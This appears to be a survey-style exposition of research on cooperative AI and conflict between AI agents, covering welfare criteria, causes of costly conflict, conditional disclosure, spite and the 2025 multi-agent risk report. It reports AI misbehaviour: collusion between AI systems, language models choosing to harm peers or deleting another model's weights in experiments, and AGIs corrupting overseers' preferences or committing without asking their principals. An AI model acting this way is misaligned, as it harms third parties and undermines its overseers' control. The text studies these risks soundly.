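The sum of the payoffs is highest at B, the lower payoff is highest at S, and the product is highest with the coin. All three outcomes are Pareto efficient, so the Pareto criterion doesn't rank them. Dafoe and colleagues had written that the problem of improving joint welfare is "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents. That is true of moving away from the outcomes in which both players get nothing, but not of choosing among the three efficient ones.

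Disagreement over which welfare measure to maximise can itself prevent cooperation. One method Stastny and colleagues tested trains an agent to play the policy that maximises a chosen welfare measure, and to punish a partner who departs from that policy. If two companies train their agents separately with different measures, each agent may treat the other's attempt to cooperate as a departure and punish it. The researchers found that agents able to switch between several standards of fairness cooperated significantly more. Some failures remained, because an agent that accommodates more standards is also easier to exploit.

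Joint welfare can also rank outcomes that the Pareto criterion cannot. Suppose one outcome gives two players 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, because the second player prefers the second outcome. But an impartial measure, which ignores which player is which, must rate (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). So every impartial measure that ranks Pareto improvements higher also ranks the first outcome above the second.

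Baumann recommended the Pareto criterion as a goal for learning systems, mainly because it requires only that agents not miss easy gains for everyone. Requiring the highest joint welfare would be stricter, and agents with different ideas of fairness might never achieve it. Baumann also described cooperation failure more bluntly than Dafoe and colleagues had: "A failure to cooperate is a Pareto-inefficient outcome".

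### Exclusion, collusion and coercion as side effects

Both criteria depend on whose welfare counts. Dafoe and colleagues noted, as a possible downside of cooperative ability, that agents who cooperate well can harm people outside their group. For example, cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on hidden websites help criminals cooperate. The paper used "collusion" for cooperation that undermines socially useful competition, such as price-fixing between firms or students sharing answers in an exam. The 2025 report made collusion a separate failure mode.

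A made-up example shows why price-fixing isn't a failure to cooperate under the definition in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI". Two firms can compete, fix a high price, or agree to charge a low price in return for a payment from their customers.

| Outcome | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed high price | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Competition | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Low price, customers pay each firm 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |

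Fixing the price is a success for the two firms, since each gets 5 instead of 1, but a failure when measured by everyone's total. Switching to competition would not be a Pareto improvement, because the firms would lose, but switching to the third arrangement would be. Price-fixing is therefore Pareto-inefficient if the customers count as parties and can make such a deal. If they can't make one, price-fixing may be on the Pareto frontier.

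*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* defined coercion as trying to get something from someone through threats or force, and Clifton had listed it among cooperation failures. The paper's greater concern was that the skills needed for cooperation are also useful for coercion. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats as well. Cooperation and coercion are also hard to separate because cooperation often depends on the threat of punishment. People who sign a contract, for instance, accept that a court may penalise them if they break it.

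"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" still hypothesized that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill would do more good than harm overall. It argued that cooperation directly benefits the people who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. It also predicted that gains in coercive skill would cancel out, as two chess players who both train may stay evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill would add up. Finally, it noted that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic ones.

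*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* admits that the cancelling argument works best when coercion only moves wealth around. For destructive coercion it relies on deterrence, noting that nuclear weapons made leaders more careful and so did not lead to more destruction. This is weak evidence about rare disasters, since a few decades without a nuclear war are compatible with a small yearly risk of one. The historical argument also has a gap, because a group can outcompete its rivals without making outsiders better off.

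*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* asked whether researchers could develop skills that help cooperation more than coercion. It suggested trusted mediators, and contracts that need everyone's consent rather than commitments that one party can make alone. Clifton and Sammy Martin took up the question in a seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022). They argued that the foundation should favour skills that reliably improve social welfare over "dangerously dual-use" ones, and presented early work on how to measure the difference. The foundation has since invited research on how far researchers can develop the beneficial skills separately.

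## The 2022 definition of costly conflict and its causes

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton argued that even rational AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or systems with broad abilities at roughly the human level or above) could end up in conflicts that all of them would rather have avoided. The post is part of an online series, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, in which Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) responded to an objection to research on AI conflict, that very capable systems would notice that fighting is wasteful and avoid it without anyone's help.

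Clifton defined costly conflict as ex post inefficiency, which occurs when all the agents prefer some other outcome to the one they got. Like Fearon, he judged inefficiency by the actual outcome, not the prospects beforehand, so an agent can make the best possible decision given its information and still end up in costly conflict.

The 2022 definition of costly conflict is slightly narrower than Pareto inefficiency, which requires only that one party could gain at no loss to the others. If two firms end up with 5 each when they could have had 5 and 6, the result is Pareto-inefficient, but it isn't costly conflict because the first firm has no reason to prefer the alternative. The difference disappears if the second firm can give the first part of its gain.

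Clifton's 2020 agenda seemed to treat destructive conflict as a kind of event, such as a war, and its wastefulness as a separate fact. In 2022, Clifton defined costly conflict by its waste. By this definition, two hunters who both settle for hares when they could have caught a stag together are in costly conflict, although neither has attacked the other. Clifton acknowledged in a footnote that the definition doesn't single out especially bad conflicts.

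Clifton called agents rational if they maximise expected utility, meaning they choose the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. He thought his list of causes would hold whichever decision theory the agents used, although agents using some theories may avoid conflict more often. For example, an agent using evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a sufficiently similar opponent.

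### Six causes and the argument that there are no others

Clifton named private information, inability to commit, and miscoordination as the three main causes of costly conflict between rational agents. He believed these covered everything except a few implausible edge cases. An appendix lists all six causes, which he divided by whether the agents could be in equilibrium, with each correctly predicting the others' strategies.

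| Cause | Possible in equilibrium? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that agents can't or won't disclose | Yes | A country demands too much because it doesn't know how willing its rival is to fight |
| Inability to commit to a cooperative outcome | Yes | Both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| A stake that agents can't divide or allocate by lottery | Yes | Two countries fight over a holy site |
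| Settling on an inefficient equilibrium when a better one exists | Yes | Both hunters choose the hare |
| Miscoordination | No | Both drivers dare in Chicken because each expects the other to swerve |
| Fear of agents that punish cooperation | No | A program always defects because it thinks its opponent punishes programs that are willing to cooperate |

Clifton's argument that the list is complete starts with agents that know everything relevant about one another, and relies on a 2010 theorem by Kalai and three co-authors. Suppose such agents can make conditional commitments and can all act on the same random signal, such as a public coin toss. Then any possible result that gives each agent more than it could guarantee for itself can be an equilibrium, including efficient ones. So if every equilibrium of a game is inefficient, either the agents can't make the necessary commitments, or an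 efficient result requires a lottery that they can't hold.

The commitments have to be conditional because, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out, an unconditional commitment doesn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs given earlier, if one player promises unconditionally to cooperate, the other does better by defecting, getting 0 instead of −1. If the first player instead promises to cooperate only if the other does, the other gets −1 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Campaigners for a national popular vote in US presidential elections also use conditional commitments, asking each state to promise its electoral votes to the national winner if enough other states do the same.

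The last reason a game might have no efficient equilibrium is that agents have private information they can't or won't disclose. Even if an efficient equilibrium exists, the agents may settle on a worse one, as when both hunters choose the hare. Clifton thought this unlikely, because the agents would have to be good enough at coordinating to reach an equilibrium but still choose a bad one.

In the remaining cases, at least one agent predicts the others wrongly. The agents may miscoordinate, with each playing its part in some efficient equilibrium but not all in the same one. Otherwise, at least one agent must be using a strategy that belongs to no efficient equilibrium. Clifton argued that agents capable of conditional commitment would use such a strategy only if they feared that others would punish them for being willing to cooperate.

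Suppose two programs that can read each other play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can also punish the other, leaving it with −5. A program willing to cooperate gets −1 against most opponents but −5 against one that punishes cooperators. A program that always defects gets −2 against either kind of opponent. Defecting is therefore better only if the program assigns a probability above 25% to meeting a punisher. Clifton considered this situation implausible, but assuming that agents are rational does not rule it out.

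Clifton considered only agents that maximise expected utility, so the 2022 list leaves out conflicts that result from error. An earlier overview of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk included a cause that isn't on the list, which is that an agent may misread what another has done and punish it for a violation that never happened. Its example was the near miss involving Stanislav Petrov, when a nuclear warning system falsely reported a launch. Such mistaken punishment presumably belongs under inability to commit, since agents that could bind themselves would have less need to watch for violations and punish them.

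Indivisible stakes are also an awkward case, because they are on the full list of causes even though Clifton wrote elsewhere in the post that rational agents who fight over such a stake are not in an inefficient conflict.

### A rational gamble over territory

The earlier territory example showed that A may rationally risk a war when it doesn't know what fighting would cost B. Slightly different figures also show how much this wastes. War is still worth 50 to A, but B's cost is now 30 with probability 0.7 and 10 otherwise. B will accept any demand up to 90 if its cost is 30, but only up to 70 if its cost is 10.

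If A demands 70, B always accepts. If A demands 90, B accepts with probability 0.7, and otherwise they go to war, which is worth 50 to A. Demanding 90 therefore gives A an average of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78. This is more than 70, so A demands 90, and war follows 30% of the time.

When war comes, A can expect 50 points and B 30. Both would have preferred to split the territory 60–40, so this is costly conflict. The gamble leads to war 30% of the time, and war destroys 20 points, so the average loss is 6 points. A accepts this loss because the higher demand gains it an extra 20 points when B would rather concede than fight.

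DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, gave the general condition for a similar model, in which A is uncertain about B's strength instead of its cost of war. In the terms of the example, A takes the gamble if the chance that B is the tougher type is less than

g / (g + w)

where g is how much more the tougher type would insist on, and w is the combined cost to both sides of a war with that type. Here both are 20, so the threshold is 50%, and the actual chance is 30%. If A's cost of war rose from 10 to 50, the threshold would fall to 25% and A would make the safe demand instead.

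### Disclosure with conditions attached

If B could prove that its cost of war was 10, A would demand only 70 and there would be no war. Economists have shown that the ability to prove such things is often enough to make agents reveal all their private information. Agents assume that anyone who stays silent is weak, so the strongest reveal their strength. The next strongest then gain nothing by staying silent, so they reveal theirs too, and so on.

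This process can fail if the proof reveals too much. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, a country can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover a weak point in its defences. Suppose an attack on the weak point would cost B 15. If the low-cost B admitted inspectors, A would demand 70 and then attack the weak point, leaving B with 15 instead of the 30 it could expect from war. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and A still gambles.

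DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with conditional disclosure. B admits the inspectors only if A has committed not to use what they learn about the weak point and to accept 65 if they find that B's cost is 10. The low-cost B gets 35 instead of 30. A high-cost B gains nothing from inspection and stays silent, so A can infer that it is safe to demand 90. War is avoided, and A's average rises from 78 to 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 65 = 82.5.

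They proved that agents able to disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium. Each agent submits a device that reads the other agents' devices. If all the devices match the agreed set, they disclose their owners' private information to one another and carry out the agreement. If one device doesn't match, the other devices punish its owner without disclosing this information to that agent.

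A device that cooperates only with an exact match would not cooperate with a differently written device that behaved the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, therefore described a program that simulates the other programs and cooperates if they would. Programs that simulate each other could go on doing so forever, so this one occasionally cooperates without checking. If it skips the check 1% of the time, an opponent can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by cheating.

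From this result, Clifton concluded that agents would fail to disclose conditionally only if doing so was infeasible. It may often be infeasible. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that no human institution or AI system yet had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. Showing source code to a rival could also reveal secrets. They suggested placing copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where the copies could inspect one another and report only what the agents had agreed to share. Independently trained systems might still be unable to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also calls the requirement to reveal strategies or source code potentially impractical.

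The proof also assumes that agents start with the same beliefs about one another's private information. The Center on Long-Term Risk overview treated differences in these starting beliefs as a danger in themselves, since a target may not believe a threat that the threatener intends to carry out.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the proof shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists, and there are usually many. In the territory example, A and B could settle on any split that gives A between 50 and 70, but they would have to choose the same one.

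### Miscoordination and incompatible commitments

In the 2022 series, miscoordination is a cause of conflict. It occurs when agents make incompatible choices even though a peaceful equilibrium was available. The 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation uses the word for a separate kind of failure that occurs among agents that share a goal.

Chicken is a simple case. With the payoffs given earlier, a driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability x can expect x − 10(1 − x) from daring and −(1 − x) from swerving. Daring is better when x is above 0.9. Two drivers who each put the probability at 0.95 expect 0.45 from daring and −0.05 from swerving, so both dare and crash.

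Both drivers would have preferred any of the other three outcomes to a crash. Neither is irrational or has private information about its payoffs, but each has wrongly predicted what the other would do. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, they also crash occasionally, but each has correctly estimated the other's chance of swerving.

A worse crash would make drivers more cautious. If each driver lost 100 instead of 10 in a crash, daring would make sense only if the other driver's probability of swerving were above 0.99, and the two drivers in the example would both swerve. More severe consequences therefore reduce the risk of miscoordination, but agents can still end up in conflict if each is confident enough that the other will yield.

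Clifton's central example of catastrophic conflict from miscoordination is incompatible commitments. Agents may bind themselves in advance to accept only certain settlements and to punish anyone who refuses them, but the settlements they commit to may differ. He calls the more familiar problem, in which agents can't bind themselves to peace, the "commitment inability problem" so that readers won't confuse the two.

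Suppose A and B can each commit to a minimum share of the territory before they negotiate, and that they split evenly whatever their commitments leave open. Both know that war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. A thinks B will insist on at least 30 with probability 0.8 and on at least 50 with probability 0.2. A commits to 70, which gets it 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 on average, since the two go to war if B insists on 50. Insisting on only 50 would get it 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58.

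B reasons in the same way. It thinks A will insist on at least 50 with probability 0.8 and on at least 70 with probability 0.2. Insisting on 50 gives B an average of 46, while insisting on 30 gives it 38, so B commits to 50. The two commitments add up to 120, but the territory is worth only 100, so A and B go to war.

### Why better commitment and disclosure would not be enough

Clifton accepted that AGIs might be much better than people at commitment and disclosure. They could let rivals inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor system whose only goal is to carry out a treaty. But he gave three reasons why private information and inability to commit might cause conflict anyway:

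- An AGI might put off making itself more transparent because the work would be slow and leave it at a critical disadvantage to its rivals.
- Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could redesign themselves or examine one another.
- Some facts might be too complex to disclose. The only way to find out how willing a vast civilisation is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it.

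Incompatible commitments would remain even if none of these obstacles existed. In the last example, neither side hid its strength or costs and both could make perfectly credible commitments, but each had to commit before it knew what the other would commit to. If B committed first and A could see it, A would give way, since it would get 50 whether it accepted B's terms or insisted on 70 and went to war, so both sides would want to commit first. Clifton therefore expected that agents would sometimes have to commit under uncertainty, whatever their abilities.

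Clifton also warned that better commitment and disclosure abilities could make things worse. Agents that can commit more credibly can get into more trouble when their commitments are incompatible. Smaller improvements could also increase losses from conflicts that perfect abilities would prevent, for example by encouraging agents to commit to carrying out threats more often. To support this, he cited the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal game-theoretic modelling, which outsiders can't easily check.

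Conditional commitments could still reduce the danger. Two agents could agree to use a particular bargaining procedure if their commitments clash, and to use another method to choose between procedures if they prefer different ones. This helps only if agents are more likely to agree on how to bargain than on the settlement.

### Normative disagreement

Agents may make incompatible commitments because they have different ideas about fairness. Stastny and colleagues called this normative disagreement. They studied bargaining problems, which they defined as games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. A principal is the person or company that trains an AI agent and deploys it to act on their behalf.

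Some bargaining problems have an obvious answer. Suppose two players get 3 and 2 if they both choose B, 2 and 3 if they both choose S, and nothing otherwise. If they publicly toss a fair coin to decide between B and S, each gets 2.5 on average, which is optimal under every impartial measure of welfare. The asymmetric game discussed earlier, which pays 4 and 1 for B and 2 and 2 for S, has no obvious answer.

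Stastny and colleagues tested how agents from separate training runs behave when paired, using two learning algorithms and four games. Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins, have a single obvious way to cooperate. The other two, a repeated version of the B and S game and a modified coin game, are asymmetric bargaining problems.

Agents from separate runs typically still cooperated in the first two games. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse if they had learned to maximise the same measure of welfare and much worse if they had learned different measures.

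The modified coin game shows how this happens. Two players can collect a shared coin by moving onto it together, which produces the highest total payoff but benefits one of them more. Each player can also collect a coin of its own colour by itself. An agent that cares about inequality expects the disadvantaged player to take its own coin sometimes. An agent that cares only about the total payoff may mistake this for cheating and punish it.

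Two agents that both cared about total payoff scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 means the best possible result by one of the measures. When one of them cared about inequality instead, the pair scored 0.12. Allowing that agent to switch between the two measures raised the score to 0.69. With the roles reversed, the mismatched pair scored 0.92, so the failure depended on which player had which measure.

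The agents already knew each other's rewards in full, so these results support Clifton's claim that disclosure is not enough. However, the games were simple and the agents couldn't discuss their differences. Stastny and colleagues addressed this with a proof that applies even to agents that can communicate. In the B and S game, suppose each agent holds to the arrangement that its own principal prefers, and that both arrangements are equilibria. The first player then can't get more than 2, its payoff under the S arrangement. If it could get more by insisting on B against an opponent playing S, it would have a reason to abandon the S arrangement, so that arrangement wouldn't be an equilibrium. For the same reason, the second player can't get more than 1, its payoff under the B arrangement. A coin toss between the two arrangements would have given them 3 and 1.5 on average, so both do worse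 by insisting.

The Center on Long-Term Risk overview suggested that AI developers could prevent such clashes by agreeing on the standards their systems will use in bargaining. Clifton's remedies in 2022 included agents that can adapt to different norms and a manual to help human overseers judge which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage in an AI system. He didn't think researchers necessarily had to solve the theory of bargaining first. It might be enough for early AI systems to start with ideas about bargaining that are good enough to keep them from locking in catastrophic commitments before they have had time to think.

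## Conflict that one side does not find costly

The causes on Clifton's 2022 list explain how AGIs could end up in a conflict they would all rather have avoided. But an AGI could also get into a conflict that suits it. To allow for this, Clifton and colleagues used "conflict" in their series to mean conflict that is "costly by our lights", unless they specified otherwise. Their example was a war that destroys resources that would otherwise have gone to things people value.

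Clifton and colleagues expected such a war to be bad for the AGIs too, but an AGI that wants its rival ruined may consider the destruction worth it. Conversely, if two AGIs that care nothing for people have already taken everything and then fight over it, both may lose heavily while people lose little more. Clifton and colleagues still saw a reason to prevent some of these conflicts, which could lead to outcomes worse than extinction. They didn't specify whose values "our lights" refers to, although people disagree about which losses matter.

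They then asked why AGIs wouldn't avoid such conflicts by default, and concluded that at least one of two claims would have to be true:

- "Conflict isn't Costly": there is no outcome that all the AGIs in the dispute would prefer to conflict.
- "Capabilities aren't Sufficient": AGIs that are capable enough to get into a conflict that is costly for them may not be capable enough to avoid it.

If both claims were false, the AGIs would have a better option than fighting and could reach it. Private information, inability to commit and miscoordination all support the claim about capabilities. The claim about costs needs different support, because it is false if there is even one settlement that every side prefers to fighting, however slightly.

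### Pure spite and unforgivingness

Clifton described two ways in which conflict might not be costly for at least one agent. (He introduced them as cases in which "Conflict isn't Costly" is false, which must be a slip for "true".)

A purely spiteful agent behaves as though its aim were to minimise another agent's payoff. In the territory example, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If A only wants B to have as little as possible, it prefers war to any split that gives B more than 30, and B prefers war to any split that gives it less than 30. So no split is better than war for both, even though B is not spiteful and would be willing to settle.

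The other is unforgivingness, in which an agent that can't get its preferred settlement would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept a different one. If A will accept only 70 and B will accept only 50, they fight. Unlike the two sides with incompatible commitments earlier, which chose their commitments and would both have preferred a compromise to war, unforgiving agents prefer to fight. One unforgiving agent doesn't necessarily cause a war, since an ordinary B would rather accept 35 from an A that insists on 65 than fight for 30. Clifton cited a 2003 model by Abreu and Sethi in which a minority of such agents can persist in an evolving population if being more rational has a disadvantage.

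Clifton thought both cases unlikely and treated them as the extremes of a spectrum of conflict-prone preferences, which shrink the range of outcomes an agent prefers to conflict. Milder versions leave some acceptable settlements but make the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

Risk-seeking is one of these preferences. Suppose A has a project that needs at least 90 units of the territory, and A cares about nothing else. War gives A a 60% chance of holding 90 units after the losses from fighting, while B would never peacefully concede more than 70. A therefore fights, even though it doesn't want to hurt B.

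### How spite narrows the bargaining range

Spite makes war seem less bad to an agent, because damage to the other side partly makes up for the agent's own losses. In the territory example, suppose each side values an outcome at its own share minus s times the other's share. If s = 0, each side cares only about its own share, and if s = 0.5, a loss of 2 for the rival is as good as a gain of 1 for itself.

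A then values a split that gives it x at x − s(100 − x), and values war at 50 − 30s. It prefers the split if x is greater than (50 + 70s)/(1 + s). By the same calculation, B prefers the split if x is less than (70 + 50s)/(1 + s).

| s | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 66 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
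| 1.5 | 62 | 58 | none |

At s = 1, 60–40 is the only split left that both sides would accept, and both are indifferent between it and war. Each side loses 10 in a war but gains as much from the rival's loss of 10, so the two cancel out and the dispute becomes a constant-sum game.

When s is greater than 1, both sides prefer war to the 60–40 split, and no other split is better than war for both. War is therefore Pareto-efficient, by their own preferences, compared with any peaceful division. The threshold is the same if war is judged by its actual result. If A wins and holds 90 to B's −10, both would have preferred B to hand over the territory at the start if s is less than 1, but neither would if s is greater than 1.

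With s = 1.5, both sides would even prefer a war that cost each of them 25 to one that cost each of them 10, so escalation would count as a Pareto improvement if judged by their preferences alone. This is a strong reason for a separate notion of conflict that is costly by our lights.

If only A is spiteful, the range narrows as s grows but never closes. At a 70–30 split, B gets what it expects from war and A gets 20 more than it expects from war, so A still prefers to settle if it puts any value on its own share. With s = 0.5, the range for A's share is 56.7 to 70.

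One-sided spite can still cause wars when there is private information. In the earlier example, an A without spite would demand 90 instead of a safe 70 if the chance of facing the tougher type of B was below 50%. With s = 0.5, that threshold rises to 60%, because A also values leaving B with less. If the chance is 55%, an A without spite demands 70 and gets peace, while a spiteful A demands 90 and has a 55% chance of war.

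### Indivisible stakes reconsidered

In a footnote to the 2022 post, Clifton claims that rational agents who fight over an indivisible stake are not in an inefficient conflict, but he does not argue for it in full. The reasoning seems to be that if the whole territory must go to one side, and no other payment can compensate the loser, the side that gets nothing would rather fight, so no available outcome is better for both sides than war.

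In the 2020 agenda, by contrast, both countries did better on average with a simulated war than with a real one. Whether the real war is inefficient therefore depends partly on whether a lottery like the simulated war counts as an available outcome. The 2022 post leaves this unclear, because Clifton also used a fight over a holy site as an example of inability to commit.

The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the ex post test in his definition of costly conflict. Whoever wins the war, both sides would have preferred the loser to surrender the whole territory at the start, so the war was costly by that test. The footnote is right only if the test uses what each side expects beforehand. Strong spite on both sides is a better example of conflict that isn't inefficient, because it qualifies under either test.

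### Where spite could come from

The Center on Long-Term Risk followed up the 2022 series with a post on spite, *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. The post defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This covers vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group as well as a general wish to harm others. An agent that punishes a cheater only to deter future cheating isn't spiteful by this definition.

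They described four ways training could produce spite. One is that spite can work as a commitment device. In the territory example, a spiteful A with s = 0.5 will reject anything below 56.7, while an ordinary A would accept 50. If B knows this, it has to offer more, so training that rewards good bargaining results may favour the spiteful agent.

Spite may also directly improve an agent's score. If developers keep whichever agent does best relative to its opponents, an agent that gets 4 points while its opponent gets 1 will be chosen over one that gets 5 while its opponent gets 7. This is why the Center's researchers suggested selecting agents on absolute performance and, where possible, replacing zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills.

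An AI could also learn spite from people, who often retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. It might even learn spite from people who are not spiteful, since negotiators tend to overestimate how far their interests are opposed, and Clifton warned that an AI could mistake this error for a wish to harm the other side.

Finally, spite could result from training that generalises badly. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because any defection would bring endless punishment. If no agent defects during training, none carries out the punishment, so the agents never learn that it is excessive.

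The Center's researchers thought that reducing spite was only moderately more likely to do good than harm. If B learns that A is no longer spiteful, B can offer it 50 instead of 56.7, which hurts people if A is the system that shares their values. They expected this effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is or may have already made commitments. They were less sure that developers could influence the preferences of a misaligned system, the case where they thought the work would matter most.

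### Tests on language models

Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, proposed measuring spite, vengefulness and risk-seeking in existing AI systems, along with punitiveness, the tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers. Few of the experiments published since test spite directly. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, come closest. They asked eight language models to choose among four options, each giving points to the model and to a peer. After the model chose, they told it whether it was ahead or behind, then which option the peer had supposedly picked, and let it change its choice each time. They ran 896 conversations with each of three sets of payoffs.

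One set offered 5 points for the model and 7 for the peer, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. The choice gives a rough estimate of s for a model that subtracts s times the peer's points from its own. Such a model should take the first option if s is below 1/6, the second if s is between 1/6 and 2/3, the third if s is between 2/3 and 3/4, and the fourth if s is above 3/4.

With this set, Llama-4-Maverick moved from moderate choices to ones that severely harmed the peer, even when they also harmed Llama-4-Maverick, while Mistral-Small-3.2 remained cooperative. In another set, a Qwen 3 model gave up 4 points to reduce the peer's score after seeing the peer make an aggressive choice. According to that set's description, the gap between their scores was the same for every option, so giving up points didn't improve the model's relative position.

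The summary scores in *neuralFOMO* are harder to interpret. One is supposed to measure how much a model prioritizes its own points, but its formula gives a score of zero to a model that takes the most points available. The points were also worth nothing, and the prompts drew attention to who was winning, so the models may have been playing the role of a competitor.

Training can change such choices. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. The model was also consistently more selfish and individualistic on other tests after this training, including Social Value Orientation, in which the subject chooses six times how to divide money with someone else.

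This test, however, distinguishes selfishness from spite. It converts a subject's choices into an angle, as described in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026). Angles between −12.04° and 22.45° count as individualistic, roughly meaning indifferent to what the other person gets. Only subjects below −12.04° count as competitive, meaning they tend to leave the other person with less. Jiao and colleagues reported a shift towards individualism, which on its own would leave the bargaining range as wide as Fearon's.

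Evidence on revenge is mixed too. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes simulations of a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish one another. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next ranged from −0.13 to +0.12, so the agents hardly retaliated. *Outraged AI* (2025), by contrast, concluded that emotion influenced models more than cost did when they acted as outside observers who could pay to punish an unfair division of money. Punishing on someone else's behalf may be desirable, though, and Taylor warned against confusing punitiveness with the enforcement of norms.

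*The Pain Axis* (2026) describes an experiment that altered a model's internal activity instead of its training. Without the change, the model never deleted another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) when doing nothing was an option. When its activity was pushed in a direction associated with pain, it deleted them 58% of the time, compared with 21% for a random direction. But the push towards pain also led it to delete its own weights 75% of the time, which looks more like general destructiveness than a wish to harm a rival.

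### Conflict that no principal would endorse

Clifton and colleagues also defined unendorsed conflict as conflict caused by AGIs and resulting from a sequence of decisions that none of the AGIs' human principals would endorse after an appropriate process of reflection. They introduced the term to ask whether technical work on conflict would add anything to work on intent alignment, which aims to make AI systems try to do what their overseers want.

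This excludes wars that the principals want. If a government tells its AI to start a clearly unjustified war, the problem is the government's motives, which neither better alignment nor better bargaining software is meant to fix. Taylor made a similar point about traits such as spite, arguing that an operator who approves of the trait will be reluctant to remove it, while a fully aligned system will try to remove it on its own if its operator disapproves.

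Intent-aligned AGIs could still get into unendorsed conflict, according to Clifton and colleagues. They might unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences, or adopt designs that prevent them from disclosing information or making commitments. A catastrophe might also prevent the overseers from correcting an AGI that had misunderstood what they wanted.

The definition refers to a sequence of decisions, so it matters how the conflict came about. Suppose an AGI commits to insisting on 70 percent of the territory without asking its principal, and the other side refuses. The principal might then approve of fighting, to keep future commitments credible, but would never have approved of the original commitment. The conflict could still count as unendorsed.

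Unendorsed conflict is not the same as costly conflict. Demanding 90 risked war but gave A a better average outcome than the safe demand, so A's principal might endorse the gamble even after a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Conversely, a war between two AGIs with s above 1 may be efficient by their own preferences although no human wanted it. The word "none" in the definition also excludes any war that one side's principal would endorse, even if the other side's principal objects.

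Clifton and colleagues admitted in a footnote that the definition is vague, and that it is hard to specify what it means to endorse something after an appropriate process of reflection. They kept it because they saw no easy way to separate what technical work can achieve from what depends on human motives, and said they would try to use examples in which the answer was obvious. The answer is less obvious for a leader who goes to war over national honour, who might regret it after a week of reflection and approve of it again after a year. The test also can't simply be whatever the principal ends up believing, because an AGI could then make almost any war count as endorsed by corrupting its principal's preferences.

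## The 2025 report that separates miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Clifton's 2022 series was about why highly capable AI systems might fight when all of them would rather not. The Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also covers the AI systems that existed at the time, and failures that few people would describe as fighting. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, wrote it with 43 co-authors from universities, AI companies and research organisations. Clifton led the section on conflict with Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. According to a note beside the author list, not every author endorses every claim.

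Hammond and colleagues left out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, so they did not cover alignment. They wanted to describe how groups of AI agents could do harm, whereas Clifton's 2020 agenda had mainly proposed research and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had mainly asked which abilities cooperation requires.

### Two questions about a group of agents

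The 2025 report sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly shared or completely opposed.

| Do people want cooperation? | Identical objectives | Partly shared objectives | Opposed objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Miscoordination | Conflict | (empty) |
| No | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion, but only within a subgroup |

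Miscoordination means that agents with the same objective fall short of the best result they could have achieved. Conflict is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier. Collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Even pure opposition leaves room for some cooperation when there are three or more agents.

The definitions of miscoordination and conflict are worded differently but amount to the same test. Suppose two robots score 10 as a team if they divide their work well, 7 if they get in each other's way and 0 if they drop the load, and each robot cares only about the team's score. Any outcome below 10 is worse for both robots than an outcome worth 10, so falling short of the optimum is the same as being off the Pareto frontier. The shortfall can also be measured, since a team that scores 7 is 3 points short.

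When motives are mixed, there is usually no single best outcome to measure from. In the game of B and S described earlier, one efficient outcome gives the players 4 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 2. Two players who end up with nothing are off the frontier, but how far off depends on which efficient outcome is used for comparison. The definition of conflict therefore determines only whether an outcome counts as conflict. No outcome of a constant-sum game does, because every outcome is on the frontier, which is why one cell is empty.

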